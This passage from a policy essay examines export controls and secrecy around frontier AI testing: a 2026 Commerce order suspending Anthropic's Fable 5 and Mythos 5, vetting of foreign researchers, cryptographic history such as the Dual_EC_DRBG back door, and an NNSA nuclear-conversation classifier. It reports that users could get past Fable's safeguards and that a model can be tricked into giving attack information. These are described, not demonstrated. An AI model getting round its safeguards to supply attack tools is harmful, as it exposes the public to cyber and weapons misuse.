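| Model weights | Probably | Probably not, unless Commerce has specifically required one |

The method is exempt even as a draft, as long as the team is free to publish it. The developer can check the draft for its own confidential information, but if the developer can veto the report for any reason, the exemption probably doesn't apply. Even without the exemption, most methods would need no licence, because they don't explain how to make anything on the control list.

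The transcript is harder to classify because the control list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. A detailed account of how to build the browser attack could fall into this category. But the category excludes information exchanged to get a flaw repaired, so the tester could discuss the transcript with the browser's maker for that purpose. A licence exception for cybersecurity items also allows many exchanges with foreign colleagues.

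The law is less clear if the Indian tester gets the attack directly from the model. No American handed it over, so it isn't obvious who exported it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the exporter is most plausibly the company that developed the model and provided access, even if the user tricked the model into answering. The article also reports that every model tested from four leading American developers answered ordinary questions with information that probably fell under the State Department's stricter rules for military technology in at least one category, although nobody built the items to check that the answers were right.

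If any part of an AI model counts as technology under the export rules, the weights do. A January 2025 rule would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Without it, no list entry clearly requires a licence for the Indian tester, though Commerce can impose a requirement by letter. Working openly wouldn't exempt the nonprofit from such a requirement, because the fundamental research exemption doesn't cover technology that someone supplies for use in the research. If the team were testing an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, the weights would already be public, and sharing them with the tester wouldn't require a licence.

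A biological test could be easier or harder to share with foreign researchers than a hacking test. The Commerce Department lets exporters send some biological technology without a licence to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants, including India, cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. But the State Department requires authorisation to share technical data on militarised pathogens with almost any foreigner (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*). A team may not know which rules apply until it sees what the model has written.

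### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos went to a limited group with some safeguards removed. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then told the government that people could get around Fable's safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", inside or outside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were American, so that night it switched off both models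 for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too.

Sacks and Anthropic described the danger very differently. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, described a grave flaw that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and said Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any trick. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

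Lutnick relaxed the order after two weeks. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no export order is publicly known.

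On 30 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future releases. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic began restoring Fable on 1 July.

A civilian department issued the order, and defence agencies don't seem to have made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that such a letter didn't need formal approval from the Defense Department. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked who had analysed the risk, he pointed to CAISI, a civilian testing body. Baran says that reviewers at the NSA had also raised concerns, so the agency may have influenced the outcome.

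Nobody has published the assessment behind the order. A few figures from it would have helped outsiders choose between the two accounts: how many serious flaws Fable found when testers used the technique and when they didn't, and how many GPT-5.5 found in the same code. The government could have released these figures without describing the technique or the flaws.

### Whether Commerce had the power

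Commerce relied mainly on a statute and a regulation. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls it unprecedented to apply export law to AI models and access to them.

The statute, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as telling a particular person that they need a licence, which seems to describe Lutnick's letter. However, the controls apply to technology the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment, and there is no public sign that Fable or Mythos went through that process. Four House members from both parties asked about this on 18 June in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

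The government could reply that an emergency control would be useless if officials had to wait months for comments. This argument has some force, because Congress expressly allowed interim controls. The government could also point out that BIS listed AI among possible emerging technologies in 2018 and asked for comments then. That argument is weaker, because BIS was asking which technologies to identify, several years before these models existed.

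The same section forbids controls on material that another law protects, including "informational materials" such as books and films. Section 4817 incorporates this limit by reference, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as part of sanctions law and absent from the export regulations. A challenger could therefore argue that Fable's answers are informational materials. A court might accept that argument for an essay but reject it for a working attack program.

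The regulation, section 744.22, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will get the item. Lutnick's order also covered Canadians, Japanese and Britons. Commerce more often uses letters like his to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

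Officials could answer that the regulation covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Chinese intelligence officer could use an account registered in Toronto, and Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality. This reasonably explains a broad limit on customers, but it is much less convincing for Anthropic's foreign employees, because the company already knew who they were.

The weakest part of the case is the assumption that using a model remotely releases it. A Fable customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, but never sees the weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export when the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters evidently thought Commerce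 needed more power, though courts are often reluctant to infer much from a bill that hasn't become law.

Commerce has two better replies. One is that access to a model may amount to a gradual transfer of technology if enough of its answers can reproduce much of its ability. In a process called distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to object code, from which engineers can sometimes recover something like the source code. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so making a technology possible to extract doesn't normally count as releasing it.

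The other reply is that some of the answers are themselves technology. If Fable explains how to build a controlled attack tool, Anthropic has released that explanation to the user. This argument is fairly strong for the dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its use for translating letters or planning lessons. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous uses from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

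The government's position that using Fable releases the model's technology also creates a problem for the government. It implies that Anthropic was releasing the technology to almost anyone who subscribed, which resembles publication, and published technology is exempt. Officials could reply that the technology isn't available "without restrictions", because Anthropic limits where people may use its models and what they may do with the answers, and they may well be right. If access does not release the technology, the publication argument fails, but so does most of the order.

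Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", while the Harvard essay described it as novel and uncertain. Their views are closer than this suggests, because Rozenshtein wrote before the letter became public and also doubted that remote use was an export. The authority is strongest over the weights. If a court had upheld the order only for the weights, Anthropic could have kept selling Fable worldwide but would have had to keep the weights from its foreign engineers.

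No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a product built on Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, its lawyers' firm.

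Legion would have had trouble continuing its case. When the State Department ended a policy of refusing licences to one exporter in 2007, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed that exporter's appeal as moot because no live dispute remained. Export law also exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so a company has to argue that the department went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. An 18-day order can do a lot of damage and end before a judge rules on it.

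The threat of another order may matter more than the order itself. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. Such threats give developers another reason to resist public reports by CAISI.

### Foreign researchers and institutes

An order restricting access by nationality can exclude the people best placed to fix the problem that prompted it. Some of Anthropic's safety staff are probably foreign nationals, and for two weeks they couldn't legally use the models whose safeguards were in dispute. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick restored their access to Mythos but left the restrictions on Fable in place.

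Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. A deemed-export order would cover far fewer than that, because the estimate includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied overseas. But it would cover newly arrived researchers, many of whom are years away from permanent residency. If American laboratories can't promise them access to the main models, some will take jobs elsewhere.

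Foreign testing bodies are in a weaker position than foreign employees. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Once Lutnick's order took effect, UK AISI's London staff counted as foreign persons and needed a licence to keep using the model. Anthropic described the organisations approved on 26 June as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, so UK AISI probably had to wait until the order was fully lifted. Britain could still publish its existing findings, but it couldn't check whether a fix had worked.

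Licensing delays could exclude foreign institutes even when Commerce is willing to approve their access. Bloomfield and colleagues say an initial licence takes a month or more, while companies try to finish their evaluations within weeks. If a developer offers a model for testing 30 days before release and the British institute needs 35 days to get a licence, the model will be released before the institute can begin. BIS can grant licences that cover several years of exchanges with named partners, which would solve much of this problem for institutes that apply early.

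Ordinary export rules may already discourage safety testing. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation covering tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a narrow exemption for approved testers, with screened staff, records that the government can inspect, and foreign participants only from low-risk countries. They also credit the existing law with giving companies a reason to find out what their models tell foreigners, because the companies could be liable for it.

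The exemption would help UK AISI a great deal but would do little for a Chinese researcher at an American laboratory. This limit matters because Chinese universities train a large share of the world's AI researchers.

### Vetting people one by one

The main alternative to a ban is to judge each person by their own record and by what they could reach. Defence contractors and chipmakers have long used technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and how the company protects it. The Just Security article on vetting proposes adapting them for AI laboratories:

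- most employees would go through a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists;
- people who query unreleased models or run hacking and weapons tests would also answer questions about travel, money and continuing contacts in countries of concern;
- the few who could copy the weights or switch off safeguards would face the deepest investigation, with continued checks afterwards.

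The laboratory would also record the prompts people give its internal models and the outputs they receive, because an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file, and an ordinary access log shows only which files someone opened.

Companies can't easily do all this vetting themselves. California law gives job applicants the right to know about some outside investigations and to ask for the report, which is a problem if the report concerns foreign spies. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs defence and intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help that may include vetting. An agency could keep its sensitive evidence secret and give the company only a recommendation. This form of defence participation could widen access to research, but it would also give an intelligence agency a say in who works on AI safety, and rejected researchers might never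 learn why they were turned down.

Some politicians think that vetting cannot work for Chinese citizens. In January 2026 eleven senators urged the Energy Department to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, as New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports. They argued that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services and that Beijing can put pressure on people abroad. This objection is serious because an honest researcher with no suspicious contacts could pass every check and then get a threatening call about a parent in Shanghai. The threat doesn't depend entirely on citizenship, though, since an American citizen can also have parents in Shanghai.

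Suppose a group of laboratories employs 1,000 foreign researchers, two of whom would pass secrets to a foreign government. Vetting catches one of the two and wrongly rejects 5% of the others, or about 50 people. The laboratories keep about 948 honest researchers and one spy. A ban on foreign researchers would also remove that spy, but the laboratories would lose the work of those 948 people.

Officials might reasonably think a ban on foreign researchers was worth it if it stopped a spy from copying the weights of an unreleased model, but it would achieve almost nothing if the spy could only ask questions of a model already on sale. This example is invented, but it suggests that nationality limits make more sense for access to weights and weapons tests than for ordinary use of a model.

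Vetting would still exclude some people. The Commerce Department has no general exception for Chinese nationals like those it offers to citizens of partner countries, so a laboratory would need an individual licence for each one who worked with controlled technology. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for sharing military technical data with Chinese nationals. A laboratory that employed a Chinese safety researcher would probably have to keep them away from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but could let them study deception, reliability or resistance to manipulation.

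## Open and secret work side by side in cryptography and nuclear weapons

Anyone who proposes separate open and classified tracks for AI testing has to assume that the open track will last. Cryptography and nuclear weapons have the longest records of open and secret work side by side. American cryptographers have published research in competition with the NSA since the 1970s, and physicists have worked alongside a secret weapons programme since the 1940s. The open track did much better in cryptography, where it now supplies the ciphers that protect the government's secrets. But it reached that position only after long disputes with the NSA, and a new dispute began in late 2026, when AI companies found weaknesses that the government would not describe.

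### A cipher with unexplained parts

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, asked for a cipher that civilian agencies and businesses could use to protect their data. IBM eventually offered one. The Bureau had little expertise of its own, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

Critics distrusted DES's key, which was only 56 bits long, when IBM's earlier designs had used keys of up to 128. They also distrusted its "S-boxes", tables that replace one group of bits with another, because nobody would explain how IBM had chosen the numbers in them.

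Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University could check the key length with arithmetic. They imagined a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would try every possible key in

2⁵⁶ / 10¹² ≈ 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours.

They thought such a machine would cost about $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford. The government disputed the estimate. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. The committee kept its evidence classified, so readers could not check these findings.

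The critics were right that the key was too short. A declassified NSA history says the agency had wanted a 48-bit key and settled for 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. But the critics were wrong about the S-boxes, which made the cipher stronger. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful new way to attack ciphers, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that his team had known about the method 20 years earlier and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. IBM had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because an explanation would have taught other countries how to break other ciphers.

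Secrecy therefore protected a real advantage for about 16 years, but it also made a sound design look like sabotage, because outsiders could not tell the NSA's good advice from its bad advice.

### Attempts to control researchers

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers. He warned that its members might break export law by discussing cryptography at international meetings. Meyer wrote as a private member and didn't mention his employer, but the journal *Science* soon found out where he worked. Hellman and two students were due to present their work at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman read the papers while the students stood beside him. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own, and the Senate committee agreed.

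The following year, the government used a formal power under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act has the Patent Office show certain applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year at a time, and anyone who breaks it faces up to two years in prison. Unlike ordinary classification, the Act applies to inventions that the government neither owns nor paid for.

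George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order requested by the NSA. His chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a mistake. Carl Nicolai, a private inventor in Seattle who had designed a voice scrambler, received an order at about the same time. He had no university to support him, and the government did not lift his order until October.

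Inman wanted a more predictable arrangement, so he asked the American Council on Education, a universities' association, to convene a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and lawyers. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraints would hold back research that civilians needed to protect their data.

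Voluntary review worked only while everyone with a copy of a paper was willing to wait. Some researchers sent drafts to the NSA and to their colleagues at the same time. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Hellman's former student Ralph Merkle. Somebody gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and the government took no action against him.

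The NSA wasn't always the agency that wanted secrecy. In 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order, reportedly at the Army's request, on Shamir and two colleagues, who had invented a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. They were Israelis, had done the work in Israel and had already described it at conferences. Shamir credited the NSA with helping to get the order withdrawn. The NSA wanted researchers' cooperation, and it probably understood better than the Army how foolish the order would look to them.

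### NIST's authority and its limits

In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a large role in protecting civilian government computers. Congress objected and passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made NIST responsible for security standards for unclassified federal systems. The NSA remained responsible for classified systems and was to advise NIST on unclassified ones.

The law gave NIST authority to set standards, but NIST had few cryptographers. Under a 1989 agreement, three people from NIST and three from the NSA reviewed proposed standards before the public saw them, and disputes could go to the Commerce and Defense secretaries. Congressional auditors worried that this would let the NSA delay or block standards it disliked. In 1994 NIST approved the system behind the Clipper chip, although nearly all the public comments opposed it. The system used a secret NSA cipher and let the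 government recover users' keys. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, soon found a way to defeat the key-recovery feature, and hardly anyone bought the chip.

NIST chose the replacement for DES more openly. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit designs for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and explain their design choices. It accepted 15 candidates, and the designers then tried to break each other's work in public. Rivals found a serious flaw in Deutsche Telekom's entry at the conference where its designers presented it. The NSA reviewed the five finalists and judged all of them secure enough for unclassified government data. In 2000 NIST picked a Belgian design, Rijndael, and published a long explanation of its decision. Three years later the NSA approved AES for classified information, with the longer keys required for Top Secret.

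### Dual_EC_DRBG

The success of AES didn't protect NIST's other standards. In 2006, NIST published four methods for producing the random numbers that computers use to make keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. It stores a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of the first coordinate of *sQ*, then takes the first coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number. An observer who sees the output shouldn't be able to work out *s* or predict later outputs.

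But suppose somebody knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. The generator leaves out only 16 bits of the coordinate, so this person can try all 65,536 possibilities and recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which reveals the next secret number and therefore all the later output. Finding *d* from *P* and *Q* alone is impractical. Anyone who chose the points, however, could have picked *d* first and calculated *Q* from it.

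Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. They couldn't show that anyone had *d*, and NIST left the generator in its standard for another six years. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken commercial encryption and standards, based on documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden. *The New York Times* linked this work to Dual_EC_DRBG. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly including a back door, and the government has never confirmed that there was one.

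NIST told people to stop using the generator and asked its advisory committee for a review. The committee's outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, reported in July 2014 that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA. They said NIST should hire more cryptographers, keep better records, and be able to assess and reject the NSA's advice. In a 2004 email released around the same time, a contractor told NIST's John Kelsey that the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing *Q*. That method could have prevented the dispute, but the contractor said he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

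Whoever designed the back door, if it was one, lost control of it. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its products, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another in 2012. This probably let the intruder decrypt Juniper customers' traffic.

### What repaired trust

NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG in 2014 and later published rules for developing cryptographic standards, in which it promised to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. These steps helped, but a new open competition probably did more. In 2016 NIST asked for ciphers that could withstand quantum computers, which would break most of the encryption now used to agree keys and sign documents. It accepted 69 candidates. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, which had reached the fourth round, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The break was reassuring because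 it happened in public before anyone depended on the cipher. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024.

Not everyone trusts the result. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered the competition, sued NIST in 2022 for records of the NSA's involvement. He could still check the mathematics without trusting NIST, whereas the safety of Dual_EC_DRBG depended on how someone had privately chosen a number.

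### Findings from AI models in late 2026

AI models soon tested the post-quantum standards again. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers results about lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind the main standards. It published the results two weeks later, and the cryptographers released their own conclusions the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

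The main result is an attack that would run on a quantum computer. The number of steps it needs depends on the size *n* of each component of the lattice and on the number of components, *k*. With *k* fixed, that number grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, which is much slower than exponential growth. But NIST's standards keep *n* at 256 and get stronger by increasing *k*, so they avoid the case in which the attack has the greatest advantage. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions. Older attacks need fewer operations, but they are still far beyond practical reach.

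CIRG expected the attack to improve and recommended the highest security level each application could support. It also asked AI companies to share their unsuccessful attempts, including which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into attacking each one. A report that no attack was found means little unless outsiders know how hard the companies looked.

A separate set of findings remains secret. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a joint statement about them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did not name the affected systems. It told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Tech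 Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

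| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in current encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Published | Withheld |
| Affected systems | Named | Withheld, except that the post-quantum standards are safe |
| Size of the threat | Rough cost of an attack | No immediate threat, but no figures |
| Outside review | Public assessment by CIRG | No public assessment |
| Advice | Continue the move to post-quantum encryption | Move much faster |

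The Computer Security Act made NIST responsible for civilian standards, but the public learned more from the NSA. In a short statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic, remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to speed up their plans. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the independent security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) pointed out that NIST had named no vulnerable algorithms and seemed to be discussing only the published lattice work. He understood that the outside experts who knew the rest had promised to keep it secret and would lose access to information if they spoke.

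Other experts had to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the new guidance with the agency's standing recommendations and concluded, on the day of the announcement, that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He thought RSA, an older system, might still do as a stopgap. According to Soghoian, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume both were affected. A hospital that followed Valsorda might switch some equipment to RSA for a year, which a hospital that followed Prince would consider a waste of money.

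It would also have helped to publish how many steps the new method needs. The best publicly known method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break a 256-bit curve. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take an attacker 11 trillion years. A method that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still take 40,000 years, but one that needed 2⁸⁰ would take two weeks. Cryptographers might call the curve "broken" in both cases, but only the second would be an emergency for its users.

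Officials could reply that naming the curve and the cost would tell foreign code-breakers where to look and what to expect. This is a serious argument, especially if the method is simple once someone knows it exists. But Valsorda reached a likely answer in only a few hours from public documents, and a foreign intelligence agency could do the same. Confirmation would still help that agency somewhat, though it would probably help a small company with no cryptographer much more.

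### The reported pause

The secrecy also extends to research that nobody has done yet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. One source said Anthropic had held back since October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less certain that all the companies had complied. He reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

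The NSA is considering further rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers feared that the government would classify their work and then forbid them to see it, much as the 1987 secrecy order threatened to do to Shamir.

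The first look resembles the voluntary review of 1981, but the researchers are in a weaker position now. The cryptographers of the 1980s worked at many universities, needed little equipment and could publish over the NSA's objections. Only a few American companies have the best AI models, and those companies also want to win government contracts and avoid export orders. In 1989 Xerox couldn't get all its readers to comply with a request, but a similar request may be much harder to refuse today.

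The government's legal power to keep findings secret is also unclear. Classification rarely applies to a company's own research, and the Invention Secrecy Act covers only patent applications. Export law might cover some of the findings. In the 1990s, the government used it to require licences for exporting strong encryption and for publishing encryption programs online. Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged those rules as a violation of free speech. Federal judges in California sided with him, but the government relaxed the rules in 2000, before the courts had settled the question with a final ruling.

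Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts some secrecy but objects to the pause. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure when defenders need time, but distinguished these from slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop looking, they lose the chance to find weaknesses first. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in public confidence in lattice-based encryption because she co-founded a company that sells it, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

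OpenAI has supported both sides. Its joint statement with Anthropic cited Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. A day later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies did such work and who saw the results.

Soghoian opposes the restrictions more bluntly and told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The history suggests that a monopoly can last for years. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years. In the early 1970s, British code-breakers at GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. American academics published the same idea a few years later, but GCHQ's earlier invention stayed secret until 1997.

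AI probably makes such long monopolies less likely. Geo News cites estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If American companies had the findings in October, Chinese companies 90 days behind could have them in January 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption. The gap could be longer, because a rival would also have to look in the right place and spend enough on computing. But the December announcement gave every rival a reason to look. Withholding the method may give defenders some time, but a long pause in research would use up the lead that makes the secrecy worthwhile.

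### The hydrogen bomb article

Open work is harder to do on nuclear weapons than in cryptography, because Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it is created. In 1979 the US government tried to apply this rule to Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training. To show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons, Morland had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He said he had pieced it together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories, without access to classified documents.

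The magazine sent the draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department asked the editors to remove the technical sections and went to court when they refused. In March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He feared that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war, whereas a mistaken ban would restrict free speech but could be corrected later.

The court heard much of the case in private. Morland and the editors refused to apply for clearances, which would have restricted what they could say afterwards, so they couldn't see some of the evidence against them. Their lawyers could see it but not discuss it with them. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory argued that a competent person could work out Morland's ideas from published material. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with much more detailed weapons data on the open shelves of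 the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had put it by mistake.

In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had reached similar conclusions about the bomb. The government dropped the case the next day, before any higher court ruled on the born-secret rule. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

Hansen's letter ended the government's attempt to hold back the article, but nuclear secrecy continued. In 1979 the Energy Department declassified a one-sentence description of the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb and kept any elaboration classified. Someone who knows the principle still needs plutonium, factories and engineering data to build a weapon. The remaining nuclear secrets have lasted better than those in cryptography, partly because outsiders can't easily test a bomb design, while a complete cryptographic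 attack can fit in a notebook.

Secrecy makes it equally hard for outsiders to check the government's claims about its own weapons. One partial solution is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances who advise the government. In 2006 they reviewed the weapons laboratories' classified data on how plutonium ages and concluded that the cores of most American warheads should last at least a century, compared with an earlier official estimate of about 45 years. The government published a short summary that members of Congress could cite when they debated whether to build new warheads, but readers who doubted the figure couldn't repeat the analysis.

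### A filter built from secret knowledge

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, began working with Anthropic in 2024. It tried to let the company benefit from the agency's secrets without revealing them. NNSA specialists tested Anthropic's Claude model on a Top Secret computer system, where they could ask questions based on real weapons knowledge and judge the answers.

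Anthropic couldn't use those questions to train a filter for the public version of Claude, so the NNSA wrote a list of signs of a dangerous nuclear conversation, in terms general enough to share. Anthropic used the list to write hundreds of artificial conversations, some harmful and some harmless, and built a classifier, an automated filter that tells the two apart. It should let a student ask how a reactor works, for instance, but block someone asking how to build a weapon.

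Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter was about 96% accurate in early tests, catching 94.8% of the harmful conversations and raising no false alarms. Since the only errors were missed cases, these figures imply that about three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful. Harmful conversations are far rarer in real use. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous, and that the filter wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations along with nearly 10,000 harmless ones. A test with 100 harmless conversations could easily produce no false alarms even if the true rate were 1%. Anthropic saw some false alarms in real use, when people asked about nuclear events in the news, and added a second check that identified most of them as harmless.

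The main weakness is that outsiders can't tell whether the NNSA's list covers the right dangers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told *Wired* in 2025 that tests of a model with no sensitive nuclear data in its training would reveal little about whether the questions were comprehensive. The agency could reply that its own experts wrote the questions. That may well be enough for a filter, which is useful even if incomplete and which Anthropic can improve when it finds a mistake. It is a much weaker basis for a public claim that Claude can't help anyone build a bomb.

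### Conditions for an open track

The most useful comparison is between AES and Dual_EC_DRBG, because NIST had the same legal authority over both and the NSA took part in both.

| Standard | Open competition | What outsiders could check | Explanation of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Open call, but no contest between finalists | Key length; not the reasons for the S-boxes | Withheld until the 1990s |
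| AES | Yes | The whole design | Published with the choice |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | No | The possible back door; not whether anyone had the key | None for the choice of *Q* |
| Post-quantum standards | Yes | The whole designs | Published after each round |

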